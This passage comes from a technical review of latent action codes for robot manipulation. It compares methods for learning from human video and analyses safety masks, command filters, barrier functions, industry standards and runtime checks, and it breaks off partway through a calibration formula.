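*ConLA* illustrates this in LAPA by applying a code from one pair of frames to an unrelated picture. When LAPA had learned from human video, the predicted frame reproduced content from the source clip instead of moving things in the new scene. When it had learned from robot video, the scene stayed intact, but the direction was sometimes wrong, such as up and to the left instead of straight up. These are a few selected pictures without a score, but they agree with the measured embodiment-swap test, in which LAPA's codes carried the look of a substituted robot.

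In Nam and colleagues' cross-body test, the error rose by 49 per cent with their factored codes, which describe the picture patch by patch, and by 65 per cent with a single code for the whole picture. These increases are relative to each code's starting error, so they don't show how well either kind of code would control a robot.

### Methods that pull the codes together

*ConLA* uses a written category for every clip. Its human collection already sorts 220,847 clips into 174 kinds of action, and for robot video the researchers reduced the instructions to 80 labels, most of them a verb and a direction. The network splits its output in half, one half for action and one for appearance. For the action half z of clip i, a contrastive loss compares a clip p from the same category with all the other clips in the batch:

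−log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ]

The loss falls when clips in the same category have similar codes and clips in different categories do not. With the paper's value of 0.07 for τ, a clip whose similarity is 0.1 higher counts about four times as much. The model also receives each clip in reverse, which changes the motion but leaves the scene much the same, and a second loss trains the appearance half to stay the same. Only the action half goes on to the codebook.

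The method learns the codes without robot commands, but it needs those action categories. The categories also determine which differences between actions the codes preserve. If "putting a cup on a table" covers both setting the cup down and slamming it down, the loss pulls the two codes together, and only the frame-prediction loss pushes them apart.

In *CLAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead begin by learning a codebook from recorded robot commands, without any images. One network compresses 32 consecutive commands for two arms into 16 tokens, and another turns the tokens back into commands. A third network takes two video frames and selects tokens from this fixed codebook, while a small separate codebook encodes background changes. On robot video, a contrastive loss pulls the third network's output towards the code for the recorded commands. Human video has no recorded commands,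 so the target there comes from a slowly updated copy of the third network. The human codes are therefore tied to robot commands only indirectly, through the weights and codebook that both kinds of video share.

This design translates every token into gripper positions, angles and openings, which a supervisor could inspect. But Zhang and colleagues report that human hands and robot grippers in their datasets rarely received exactly the same token. They grouped the 256 tokens into 32 clusters before showing that "move right" or "put down" looked alike for people and robots. A rule that named one token would often cover the robot's version of a movement and miss the human one.

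Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *See Once, Then Act*, built ViVLA, a robot policy that watches one video of a task and then attempts it. They train its codes with cycle consistency. The system takes a code z from one clip, applies it to a frame o from another clip, perhaps of a different body, and requires the inverse model to recover the code from the result:

I(o, F(o, z)) ≈ z

The forward model can take a shortcut by hiding the code in the generated frame as a faint pattern that the inverse model learns to decode. To prevent this, the researchers add a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated frames from real ones, and penalise frames it identifies as generated.

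The method needed the discriminator to outperform codes learned in the style of Genie. On simulated tasks that the policy had not trained on, average success was 63 per cent for the full method, 55 per cent with Genie-style codes, and 49 per cent with cycle consistency but no discriminator. Even the full loss does not force a shared meaning, because a code that meant "left" for hands and "right" for grippers would still satisfy it, just as it would pass Garrido and colleagues' round-trip test.

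UniVLA uses the written instruction to separate changes that belong to the task from other changes, and it predicts pretrained image features instead of pixels. JALA aligns its codes with hand motion, which is closer to a robot command than a picture is. But hand motion is hard to get from ordinary footage. When Zhang and colleagues estimated hand positions from their videos and converted them directly into gripper commands, the estimates were noisy enough to make the policy worse in some cases.

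The simplest approach is to train on both human and robot video without an alignment term. Routray and colleagues tested this for ViPRA on a set of long simulated tasks. The success rate was 79 per cent with human and robot video together, 72 per cent with robot video alone and 69 per cent with human video alone. The probe that predicts robot commands from the codes had its lowest error with the mixture (0.84) and its highest with human video alone (0.99). Human video was nearly as useful as robot video here. But the full collection contains about 198,000 clips of each kind, so the mixture probably had twice as much video as either part, and some of the gain may come from quantity.

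### What robots learned from watching people

ConLA's main test used four simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, with 24 trials each. Every model but one was pretrained on video or robot recordings, and then all of them trained on the same 100 robot demonstrations. The researchers scored whether the robot completed the task and, separately, whether it grasped the object.

| Pretraining | Completed the task | Gripped the object |
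|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 61.4% |
| LAPA, human video | 52.1% | 66.7% |
| UniVLA, human video (rerun by the ConLA researchers) | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| ConLA, human video | 64.6% | 67.7% |
| Robot recordings with commands | 63.5% | 80.2% |

The paper presents the last two rows as the first time that human video alone has beaten robot recordings, but the gap is 62 successes against 61. ConLA's lead over LAPA is 12 trials in 96, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 13. The more informative column is the one for gripping. Compared with no pretraining, ConLA's human video raised completion by 30 points and gripping by only 6, while robot recordings raised gripping by 19. (The columns don't fit together perfectly, since on the carrot task ConLA has more completions than grips.)

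After training on human video, ConLA scored 48.2 per cent on a physical arm and LAPA scored 32.3 per cent. These scores include partial credit, such as half a point for reaching the right object. On the task of knocking an object over, ConLA scored 53 per cent with partial credit but fully succeeded in 8 of 18 trials, compared with 5 of 18 for LAPA.

CLAP's tests also support this conclusion. The researchers filmed people moving objects the robot had never handled and arranging flowers, fine-tuned the policy on these videos, and sorted the failures by type. Each column covers 20 attempts.

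| Result | New objects, no human video | New objects, human video | New bouquets, no human video | New bouquets, human video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went for the wrong object | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Failed to grasp it | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Put it in the wrong place | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Completed | 14 | 17 | 2 | 9 |

Training on human video nearly eliminated mistakes about which object to take but hardly changed the number of failed grasps. Misplaced flowers rose from 7 to 9, but the number of attempts that got as far as placing one rose from 9 to 18, so placing may have improved too. UniVLA, trained on the same kind of video, gained only one success in 20 on each task. UniVLA also differs from CLAP in its language model and training data. In a separate comparison on four tasks, giving UniVLA CLAP's language model and data raised its average success from 36 to 46 per cent. The version of CLAP that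 acts through tokens reached 60 per cent, or 54 per cent without the contrastive loss.

The demonstrators also made the transfer easier by moving their hands like a gripper, opening and closing them without complex grasps, and by wearing the camera where the robot's head camera would be. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that wider hand motions remain a limitation, and that learning entirely new tasks from human video alone is still difficult.

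ViVLA attempts new tasks after watching one video of each. On eight simulated tasks kept out of training, it succeeded 65 per cent of the time after watching the same model of arm and 63 per cent after watching a different one. The drop was small, but the second arm was replaying the same recordings, so the change of body was mild. With human videos and a physical arm, ViVLA succeeded in 37 of 50 trials on new tasks, compared with 18 for an earlier method that also watched the video and 5 for UniVLA, which received only the instruction.

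ViVLA clearly used the video. On three of the new tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 30 trials with the video and 4 of 30 without it. But the video could show the policy what to achieve without showing it how to move, and the researchers report that most failures on new tasks were imprecise grasps and inaccurate placements.

None of this lets a supervisor rely on the shared code at run time. ConLA discards its codes before the robot acts. CLAP's faster version produces commands with a separate network trained only on robot recordings. Its slower version acts through its tokens, but takes 382 milliseconds to produce a plan, compared with 70 for the faster one.

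### What the hand does that the code leaves out

The results above are consistent with what video frames can show. Nearly every clip shows which object moved and where it went, but the hand's grip on the object is mostly hidden.

Contact force is the clearest omission from video, because a gentle grip and a crushing one can look the same. People also tighten their grip by touch when something starts to slip, before the slip is visible. Routray and colleagues suggest that touch or force sensors may be necessary for finer contact. Adding a sensor to the robot would not recover what the person in the video felt, so the robot would have to learn how to respond to slipping from its own experience.

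Converting human hand movements to gripper movements also loses much of the detail of finger contact. To create robot examples from human videos, ViVLA's data pipeline places the grip midway between the tips of the thumb and index finger and ignores the other three fingers. It also assumes that the object stays fixed relative to the gripper until the movement ends. Objects therefore never slip or swing in these examples, so a robot can't learn from them how to respond when that happens.

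Speed can be lost because a code summarises the change between two frames without necessarily recording how long the change took. ConLA uses frames 30 apart in human video and 5 apart in robot video, so clips with the same code may differ in duration. Suppose a person moves a mug 40 centimetres in one second, and a robot decodes the same code into a movement that begins and ends in the same places on video but takes half a second. The speed doubles, and the energy of a collision, ½mv², quadruples. If the moving part of the robot also has three times the mass of a human forearm and hand, the energy is 12 times as large.

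Robots and people also differ in reach. A person whose hand falls short of a shelf can lean forward or take a step, but CLAP tested its robot with the base and torso locked. The code for "hand arrives at the shelf" may correspond to no feasible command on such a robot, or only to one that swings the elbow through space a person's elbow would never enter.

Head-mounted cameras add movement that a robot may be unable to copy. When someone wearing one looks up, the whole picture slides down. A robot with a fixed camera has no command with that effect, and a decoder may translate the code for that shift into an arm movement that looked similar in its training data. Xiang and colleagues' transfers between first-person clips don't test this, because both clips came from cameras worn by people.

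The care people take is harder to define than any of these. Someone carrying a pan of hot oil past a child holds it further away, walks more slowly and watches the child. Video shows parts of this, but only as small differences in movement that the training objective gives the model little incentive to encode. Skilled people also rarely spill, so videos of them contain few examples of what to do once the pan begins to tip.

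### Handing someone a knife

Passing a knife is an example of how these omissions combine. Suppose a developer learns codes from a thousand clips of people passing kitchen knives, then trains the decoder on a hundred demonstrations of a robot passing spoons. In the clips, the giver pinches the blunt back of the blade, offers the handle, waits to feel the other person pull, and lets go.

The code for holding out the object carries over well, but the grip does not, because the robot's demonstrations all show it holding a handle. The robot may take the knife by the handle and offer the blade, and every code it predicts would still match the human videos. Generating extra examples with ViVLA's pipeline might not solve this, because the pipeline does not account for which end the other person has to take. It tries grips near the estimated hand position, rejects those in which the gripper collides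 with the object, and chooses the most stable one that remains.

A person handing over a knife waits until they feel the other person take hold. Almost nothing moves during the wait, and the video doesn't record what the giver feels, so the inverse model gives this part of the clip a code that means little more than "no change". A policy trained on these frames can learn that people usually wait about half a second, and may open the gripper then, before the other person has taken hold, dropping the knife. If the policy waits too long instead, the other person pulls against a closed gripper and the blade comes free suddenly.

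A person near the robot may move while it is acting. CLAP plans 32 commands at a time, and its own robot data was recorded at 30 commands a second, so a plan lasts about a second. If the robot carried out a whole plan before looking again, a hand moving at half a metre per second could end up about half a metre from where it was when the robot made the plan.

Routray and colleagues count their robot's ability to try again after a failed grasp as a strength, which it is when the robot is picking up a cloth from a table. Here, though, the robot might see that the knife has shifted, treat this as a failed grasp, and close its gripper again on the other person's fingers.

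A full cup of tea causes a similar but less serious problem. It looks like an empty cup from the side, so the two can share a code, and a decoder trained on empty cups may move the full one fast enough to spill the tea.

### What a success rate says about safety

All the physical tasks in ConLA's, CLAP's and ViVLA's results tables involve objects on a work surface, such as blocks, toys, towels and flowers. None involves the robot giving something to a person, so the success rates are weak evidence of how a handover would go.

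Even on the tasks tested, models with similar success rates can pose different risks. ConLA and the model trained on robot recordings completed almost the same number of simulated tasks. But the model trained on robot recordings had gripped the object in 16 of its failed trials, while most of ConLA's failures came before it had gripped anything. The difference hardly matters when the object is a carrot, but a robot that never picks up a knife is much safer than one that picks it up and then fails.

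A completed task can also include a harmful contact. ConLA's robot earns a full point for knocking an object over, however hard the arm strikes. CLAP sorts only failed attempts into its three categories of wrong targets, failed grasps and wrong placements. An attempt that put the flowers in the vase would count as a success even if the arm hit the vase.

If the researchers had looked for harmful contacts and found none, 20 trials would still be compatible with harm in up to 14 per cent of attempts, and 96 trials with up to 3 per cent, by the formula used earlier for checking names. These limits would hold only for the objects and rooms in the test.

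Of these studies, Routray and colleagues' gives the clearest report of a force problem. They traced emergency braking to binned outputs, which often jumped around moments of contact. They do not report how many stops occurred, and they left policies with binned outputs out of their comparison on physical robots because the jumps could be unsafe. Their published success rates on the physical arm therefore cover only the policies they were willing to run.

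## Forbidding unsafe actions among the codes and among the controls

A developer can stop a robot from doing something dangerous by removing codes from the policy's options before the decoder runs, or by changing the commands the decoder produces. Rules about codes can be close to prohibitions a person would state, such as "don't pour", but they depend on the codes keeping their meaning. Rules about commands work whatever the codes mean, but they can forbid only what can be expressed as positions, speeds and forces.

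### The same code can be safe or dangerous

If d(o, z) is the command that the decoder produces from code z in scene o, the forbidden codes in that scene are

M(o) = {z : d(o, z) is unsafe in o}

Suppose code 12 makes an arm reach forward 20 centimetres, and the hand must stay at least 10 centimetres from anyone's body. If a person is 80 centimetres in front of the hand, code 12 leaves a gap of 60 centimetres and is safe, but if the person is 25 centimetres away, it leaves a gap of 5 centimetres and belongs in M(o).

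A fixed blacklist of codes can't account for changes in the scene. If code 12 makes the robot reach forward, forbidding it prevents the robot from reaching across an empty table, while allowing it lets the robot reach into someone's face. Even "stop" is dangerous when the gripper has just closed on a person's fingers. The developer therefore has to recompute M(o), which determines the forbidden codes, whenever the scene changes, and this requires a sensor that locates the person.

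### How errors get into the forbidden set

The most reliable way to find M(o) is to run the robot's own decoder on every code and test each resulting command. A codebook of 128 entries takes 128 runs of a small network, which a computer can finish well before the robot has to move. The test also catches the decoder's mistakes. If the code named "close the gripper" decodes to a force of 22.5 newtons and the limit for a paper cup is 10, the code goes into M(o) despite its harmless name.

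This isn't possible when there are too many codes to try, as with Moto's eight tokens. A developer may also judge the codes in a cheaper way, such as from a dictionary of names, from the forward model's pictures, or from a copy of the decoder saved before the last round of fine-tuning. Call that estimate d̂(o, z), and suppose it is never further than ε from the real command. The developer then has to forbid a larger set:

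M_ε(o) = {z : some command within ε of d̂(o, z) is unsafe in o}

For example, if a code seems to move the hand 12 centimetres towards a person 25 centimetres away, the gap should be 13 centimetres, which the rule allows. But if the estimate can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the gap could be only 8 centimetres, so the code must be forbidden.

However, nobody knows ε. The decoder's training loss gives its average error, but the margin has to cover its largest error, and the decoder is probably least accurate on codes with few labelled examples. A margin that suits common codes is too small for rare ones, and a margin wide enough for the worst code would forbid most movements near a person.

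A small margin is necessary even when the command is known exactly, because a loaded arm can overshoot its target. Engineers can measure that error directly by sending commands and recording where the arm ends up.

### Allowed codes that add up to harm

A robot can break a rule through a series of codes that each pass the test. Suppose an arm must stay at least 10 centimetres from a person. It is moving towards the person at 1 metre per second, covers 10 centimetres with each code, and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 centimetres to stop. If the gap is 40 centimetres, the code "keep going" passes because it leaves a gap of 30. But braking from there would leave a gap of only 5 centimetres, so the arm can no longer avoid breaking the rule. A second "keep going" would still pass, since it leaves a gap of 20. The mask therefore also has to exclude any code that leads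 to a scene from which every later choice ends in a violation.

Other harms depend on what happened earlier. Pouring bleach into a bucket is ordinary cleaning, and so is pouring in an ammonia cleaner, but the two together give off toxic gas. Bleach in a bucket looks much like water, so a rule based only on the current image cannot detect that adding the ammonia cleaner is dangerous. The system needs a record of what the robot poured before.

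### Masking the policy's choices

In reinforcement learning, removing actions from the policy's choice is called action masking. The system sets the probability of each forbidden code to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

π′(z | o) = π(z | o) / Σ π(z′ | o), summing over every z′ outside M(o)

When actions come from a finite list, the simplest way to forbid unsafe ones is to train a classifier on recorded violations and remove the actions it flags, as Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues mention in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018). They regard continuous actions as much harder because there are infinitely many candidates. An advantage of a codebook is that it gives a robot with continuous controls a finite list of choices to mask.

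Masking is sound under four conditions. The mask must block every unsafe code, including those that lead to a dead end, and must always leave at least one code available. It must depend only on information that the policy also receives, and the agent must train with the same mask it will have when deployed. The agent then faces an ordinary decision problem with fewer choices, and reinforcement learning can search for the best policy among the safe ones.

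The last condition is easy to break when an agent learns values. Suppose a forbidden shortcut is worth 10 in some scene and the best allowed code there is worth 2. If the learning rule still uses 10 as the value of that scene, the agent learns to go there for a shortcut it can never take.

Adding a mask only at run time causes a different problem, because it makes the policy choose rare codes more often, and the decoder translates those least reliably. Suppose an imitation policy gives a forbidden reach a probability of 90 per cent, "stop" 9 per cent, and a rare code 1 per cent. Masking the reach raises "stop" to 90 per cent and the rare code to 10. A robot that chooses two codes a second would then use the rare code about once every 5 seconds instead of once every 50, for as long as the scene lasts.

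When a code consists of several tokens, the system can sample complete codes from the policy, decode them, and discard the unsafe ones. If 90 per cent of the policy's probability is on unsafe codes, 20 samples will all be unsafe about 12 per cent of the time. The robot then needs a fallback action that is safe in that scene.

### Filters on real commands

A safety filter checks a proposed command and changes or blocks it if it would break a constraint. Dalal and colleagues' filter needs a measured quantity c, such as a temperature or a position, and a limit C. A small network learns from recorded data how much each part of the command changes c. It outputs a vector g(s) for the current state s, so that after a command a the quantity becomes approximately

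c(s) + g(s) · a

When the policy proposes μ, the filter finds the closest command that keeps this at or below C. The answer is a formula, so a computer needs only a few arithmetic steps:

λ = max(0, (g · μ + c − C) / (g · g))

a* = μ − λg

Suppose c is how far forward the hand is, in centimetres. The hand is at 62, the limit is 70, and the policy proposes to move 15 forward and 5 sideways. Only forward movement changes c, so g = (1, 0) and λ = 15 + 62 − 70 = 7. The filter sends (8, 5), which stops the hand at the limit and leaves the sideways movement unchanged.

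Dalal and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated tasks in which an agent steers a ball or a spaceship between walls. Over ten training runs per task, the agent never hit a wall, even while it was still learning. When they penalised the agent for approaching the walls instead of using the filter, it crashed in many episodes at all six penalty distances they tried. The filter needed a margin because a moving object can't stop at once, so in a box 1 unit wide it began correcting the ball's path 0.1 units from a wall.

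The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. If one person stands in front of the arm and another beside it, correcting for one may move the arm towards the other. Dalal and colleagues also found that training the model of c on episodes in which the agent repeated one random action throughout gave lower prediction error but a worse filter than training it on episodes with a new random action at every step. A developer should therefore judge a filter by the violations it prevents rather than by its model's prediction error.

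Control barrier functions handle the problem of the arm that can't stop in time. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, define one as a function B of the state that is positive only in states that are not failures, and for which some command always leads to a next state s′ with

B(s′) ≥ αB(s)

where α is at least 0 and less than 1. The filter picks the command closest to the policy's that meets this condition. For the moving arm, B could be the gap to the person, minus the required 10 centimetres, minus the stopping distance. At 1 metre per second with a gap of 45 centimetres, B is 45 − 10 − 25 = 10. With α = 0.8, the next state must have a B of at least 8, so the arm may still approach, but more slowly. With a gap of 35, B is 0 and only full braking is allowed. Because the stopping distance is part of B, a series of allowed commands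 can't add up to a collision, provided the person stands still and the brakes work as expected.

However, the method requires someone to find a suitable B, which Nakamura and colleagues call a well-known drawback. Finding one is fairly easy for an arm with known brakes and much harder for a bag of sweets.

### Limits during training and at run time

A filter that operates only at run time sends commands that the policy did not choose and may not have learned to follow up. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the limits during training as well. It works on policies that start from random noise and refine it into commands over several steps. If a step would cross a limit, the method shortens it to end exactly on the limit. For example, if a joint may not go beyond 2.0 radians, the draft command is at 1.6, and the next step would add 0.8, the method halves the step.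 The limits can apply to positions, speeds, or any other quantity that is a linear function of the commands.

They tested the method on two large robot models and four simulated two-armed tasks. Without limits, one model kept within the position limits on only 51 per cent of steps and the other on 23 per cent. That sounds alarming, but Ma and colleagues set the limits at the smallest and largest values in the demonstrations, so a violation may mean only that a joint went slightly beyond what a demonstrator had done. All the filtering methods kept every step within the limits, so the comparison is about how often the robot still finished the task. These are average success rates:

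| Model and limits | No limits | Clipped at the end | Corrected at each step | ActSafeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, position | 75.25% | 77.25% | 74.75% | 80.25% |
| π0.5, position and speed | 75.25% | 76.75% | 76.25% | 81.50% |
| Fast-WAM, position | 83.25% | 79.50% | 76.25% | 82.00% |
| Fast-WAM, position and speed | 83.25% | 81.75% | 75.50% | 83.00% |

ActSafeGuard did best among the filtering methods in every row, though mostly by only a few points. On the shoe-placing task, success fell from 98 to 3 per cent when the steps were shortened in training but the model could not learn from the shortening. The same change lowered success by only two points on a task with a cup, where the limits applied to positions but not speeds.

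ActSafeGuard's limits leave out the gripper, so the robot could still crush the paper cup. Limits set from demonstrations can also be too loose to have any effect. In the shoe task, one joint of the right arm may move by up to 3.98 radians (about 228 degrees) in a single step, compared with at most 0.15 radians in the other three tasks. A single glitch in the recordings may be enough to cause this.

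Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real arm. There, the policy acted 60 times a second, a safety controller beneath it ran 1,000 times a second, and a rate limiter prevented sudden changes in the commands. When they added the rate limiter to the simulator, the policies learned far worse. The researchers think this is because the result of a command then depended on earlier commands, which the policy could not observe. That would also explain why Ma and colleagues did not have this problem, since their speed limits depend on the current joint positions, which their policy receives as input.

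These filters all act on the final command, so they still apply if the policy picks the wrong code or the decoder mistranslates the right one. But a filter needs a state it can measure and a harm that someone can write as a constraint. "Do not pour bleach into the soup" can't be written in joint angles, because the arm makes the same movement when it pours stock.

### Filters on a learned description of the scene

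Some filters work from camera images instead of measured quantities. They use a world model, a network that compresses each image into a state vector and predicts how a command will change that vector. The vector describes the scene, unlike a latent action code, which describes a change in the scene. These filters take real commands as input, so they don't need an action decoder either.

Nakamura and colleagues built a filter to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of sweets. People labelled images as spilled or not, and a network learned a score ℓ(s) that is negative for spills. A second network learned the value

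V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′)}

where s′ is the state that follows command a. This is the lowest score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. A positive value means it can still avoid a spill.

In earlier filters of this kind, the score jumped from safe to unsafe at the moment of failure, so before then it barely distinguished riskier commands from safer ones. Nakamura and colleagues penalise steep changes in the score, which makes it fall gradually as a spill gets closer. The filter can then choose the safe command closest to the one the policy proposed, instead of switching to a separate cautious policy.

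Nakamura and colleagues compared the two kinds of filter in 20 trials from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the robot spilled the bag in 62 per cent of trials and lifted it in 38 per cent. It never spilled the bag with either filter, but it failed to lift it in 62 per cent of trials with the switching filter and in 20 per cent with the new one. From one starting position, the robot never spilled even without a filter, so only the 40 trials from the other two positions tested whether a filter prevents spills. With no spills in 40 trials, the true spill rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. Nakamura and colleagues state that their method has no formal guarantee, because the state vector, the world model and the value are all learned.

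*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user provide an image of an outcome to avoid, such as chocolates in one corner of a table. Its filter intervenes when the scene is about to become too similar to that image. The researchers set the similarity threshold using pairs of images that people had labelled as showing the same failure or not, so that the filter should recognise at least 90 per cent of the matching pairs. That guarantee covers only the comparison of images, not the network that predicts where a command will lead.

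On a real arm, the filter used a different picture each time and kept the chocolates outside the forbidden area in nearly all the recorded states. In a simulated driving task, the car stayed out of the forbidden area in 92 per cent of runs that began where this was possible. The figure was 91 per cent for a filter trained for one fixed area, so accepting new rules did little to reduce performance.

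Giving the system an image of a forbidden outcome is a more natural way to rule out something visible than writing a formula. But the system learned what counts as similar from the positions of objects, so it can enforce "nothing in this corner" but would need new labels to enforce "no bleach in the soup". Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the forbidden image resembles the world model's training images.

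### Hazards that the camera can't show

Filters on a learned state can also fail because the images don't show the hazard, a problem that also affects codes learned from video. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this with a robot holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 degrees. It failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with an ordinary camera, but lifted it every time when an infrared camera was added.

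A test of the images alone could have hidden the problem. A simple classifier judged whether the wax was too hot with 87 per cent accuracy from ordinary images and 97 per cent from infrared images. But the wax was at a safe temperature in most images, so guessing "safe" would usually be right. Kim and colleagues also estimated that ordinary images remove 22 per cent of the uncertainty about overheating, while infrared images remove 80 per cent.

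In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that either held rice or was empty. The world model trained on ordinary images could recognise a spill, but it could not tell in advance whether the bottle held rice. In more than half of the movements that spilled rice, it had predicted less than a 20 per cent chance of a spill. With a touch sensor in the gripper, it made that mistake in only one such movement.

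The researchers tried to make up for the missing sensor in a different way on each task. For the wax, they trained the world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. The filter then lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera, though often earlier than necessary. For the rice, they made the filter intervene at a predicted risk of 2 per cent, instead of the 24 per cent they used with touch. Spills from a full bottle fell to 14 per cent of trials, the same as with the touch sensor. But the filter also blocked most harmless tilts, allowing the robot to tilt an empty bottle in only 18 per cent of trials, against 60 per cent with touch.

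### Building the limits in beneath the codes

A developer can try to build a decoder that never turns a code into an unsafe command, instead of checking every code. If this succeeds, M(o) is empty in every scene, and the policy can choose any code.

For limits on single commands, this takes one line of code. If the decoder's last layer outputs a number u and the gripper receives

10 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) newtons

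then no code in any scene can make it squeeze harder than 10. This holds even if the rest of the decoder is badly wrong, and reinforcement learning can't find a way around it. The robot will also never lift anything that needs a firmer grip.

PLAS, a 2020 method for learning from recorded robot data, trains an encoder and a decoder on recorded commands, then limits the policy to the range of codes that was common in training. The decoder then mostly produces commands like those in the recordings. This keeps a reward-maximising policy from choosing unfamiliar commands whose values are overestimated, but commands that resemble demonstrations can still be unsafe. If some demonstrators swung the arm past people's heads, the decoder can produce that motion too. In a scene unlike any in the data, it may output a familiar command that is wrong there.

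In *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder policy for a legged robot to limit the force of each foot on the ground. The policy takes a code of seven numbers and the robot's state, and moves the robot in ways that resemble recorded motions. During training, the more a movement exceeded the force limit, the more likely the policy was to lose all its future reward. The researchers then trained a second policy, which chooses codes to reach a target, with no limit of its own.

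In simulation, the four-legged robot's feet exceeded the force limit 0.66 per cent of the time without this training and 0.04 per cent with it. Across six such comparisons, violations fell by a factor of 4 to 36, but never to zero. The results from the physical robot include falls and accuracy but no contact forces.

Training against one harm doesn't prevent others. In one of the humanoid comparisons, adding the force limit reduced violations the most, but falls rose from 1 to 14 in 4,096 episodes. Stępień and colleagues see no clear trend in falls across all their tests, so this may be chance. The force limit doesn't discourage a fall that keeps the force on each foot low, although a fall should earn less reward for resembling the recorded motions.

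### What safety standards measure

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO/TS 15066 supplements it for robots that share a space with people. Their limits are physical quantities: how hard a robot may press on each part of the body, how fast it may move, and how far it must stay from people.

The distance rule adds up how far the person and the robot could move before the robot stops. The usual assumed walking speed is 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and takes another 0.3 to stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres, and the robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.15 while braking. The robot must therefore begin to stop when the person is 0.89 metres away, plus an allowance for sensor error. Where contact is permitted, ISO/TS 15066 sets separate limits for each part of the body, such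 as 140 newtons for clamping a hand and 65 for the face.

An inspector can check these limits with a force gauge, a stopwatch and a tape measure, without knowing anything about codes. A rule about codes can't replace them. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally requires that a safety function fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. A robot that chooses two codes a second makes 7.2 billion choices in that time, while 300 successful checks that a code's name is right support only an error rate below 1 per cent. The gap is enormous, though the comparison is rough because the standard's figure mainly concerns equipment faults.

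The standards also do not cover many unsafe actions. For example, a robot could hand a toddler a bottle of bleach while staying within every limit on force, speed and distance.

### Which rules to put where

Limits on commands should come first, wherever someone can write them, because they still work after errors in the codes, the policy or the decoder. Rules about codes are worth adding for the harms that are left:

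| Harm | Limit on commands | Filter on a learned state | Rule about codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm hits a person | Works if a sensor locates the person | Possible, with labelled examples | Works if the developer decodes and tests each code |
| The gripper crushes a cup | Works if the cup's limit is known | Poor from images alone | Can forbid gripping, but can't select a gentle grip if both grips share a code |
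| A bag of sweets spills | Hard to write | Worked in 40 trials | Can forbid lifting the bag, which may stop the task |
| Bleach goes into the soup | Can't be written | Possible if the bottle is recognisable | Can forbid pouring while the robot holds the bottle |

The rule about codes in the last row needs an object recogniser to identify the bottle of bleach and a code that reliably means "pour". With both, the rule is short enough for a cook to understand, and the robot can still pour stock and carry bleach to the cupboard. Banning every tilting movement near the stove would be much cruder.

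A mask on latent action codes can also remove a whole movement before it starts, so the policy can pick another complete movement. If the mask was also in place during training, the policy will have learned which alternatives work. By contrast, Nakamura and colleagues' switching filter left the robot stuck in most trials because it overrode the policy without helping it find another way to lift the bag. None of the experiments above compares such a mask with a filter on commands, so its advantage is plausible but untested. The advantage also exists only where the robot's commands depend on the codes at run time.

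If a filter F sits beneath the decoder, the robot carries out F(o, d(o, z)) instead of d(o, z), and the mask needs to cover only the codes that remain dangerous after filtering:

M_F(o) = {z : F(o, d(o, z)) is unsafe in o}

The set of forbidden codes can be much smaller when a filter also limits the controls. For example, the code for reaching forward 20 centimetres no longer needs to be forbidden if the filter will stop the hand at a safe distance, so the robot can use that code near people.

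But a filter can also make a harmless sequence of codes harmful. Suppose the policy chooses "move the cup to the shelf" and then "let go", and the filter stops the hand short of the shelf because someone is standing there. If the policy then lets go as planned, it drops the cup. The system therefore has to check "let go" against where the hand actually is. The log should also record the command the robot carried out, because someone who saw only the codes would conclude that the cup reached the shelf.

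Using both layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a mask misses 5 per cent of dangerous movements, a filter misses 2 per cent, and the misses are independent, both miss the same movement in 0.1 per cent of cases. But if both get the person's position from the same camera, and someone's back blocks its view in 1 per cent of dangerous cases, both will fail in at least 1 per cent of cases, or ten times as often. A second camera, or a sensor in the arm that detects contact, would then probably improve safety more than a better mask.

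## Checking the effect while the agent runs

Masks and filters act before the arm moves, so they miss a command that stays within every limit but does the wrong thing, such as moving a cup left when the code stands for moving it right. The two networks of a latent action model could catch some of these errors. The forward model can predict what a code should do, and the inverse model can infer from the camera frames what the arm did. Garrido and colleagues note that developers often discard the forward model after training. Keeping it for this check would take some extra computing but no new networks.

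### The predict-and-compare check

1. The policy chooses a code z from the current frame o.
2. The forward model predicts the next frame, F(o, z). If a person or a classifier rejects that picture, the robot does not act.
3. The decoder turns z into a command, and the robot carries it out.
4. The camera records the real next frame o′.
5. The inverse model infers a code from the real frames, ẑ = I(o, o′).
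6. The system computes the score D = ‖ẑ − z‖.
7. If D is above a threshold τ, the system raises an alarm. Otherwise the policy chooses the next code.

Step 2 tests only the plan, while steps 5 and 6 test the decoder and the arm. If the codes come from a codebook, the score should compare their vectors instead of their token numbers, since two entries with different numbers can stand for nearly the same motion.

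A correct movement rarely scores exactly zero, because the codes that the policy predicts differ slightly from those that the inverse model infers. The developer therefore has to find out how high the score goes when nothing is wrong. A method called conformal calibration does this by recording n successful runs and sorting the highest score from each. To allow false alarms in a share α of successful runs, the developer sets τ to the score at position

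⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

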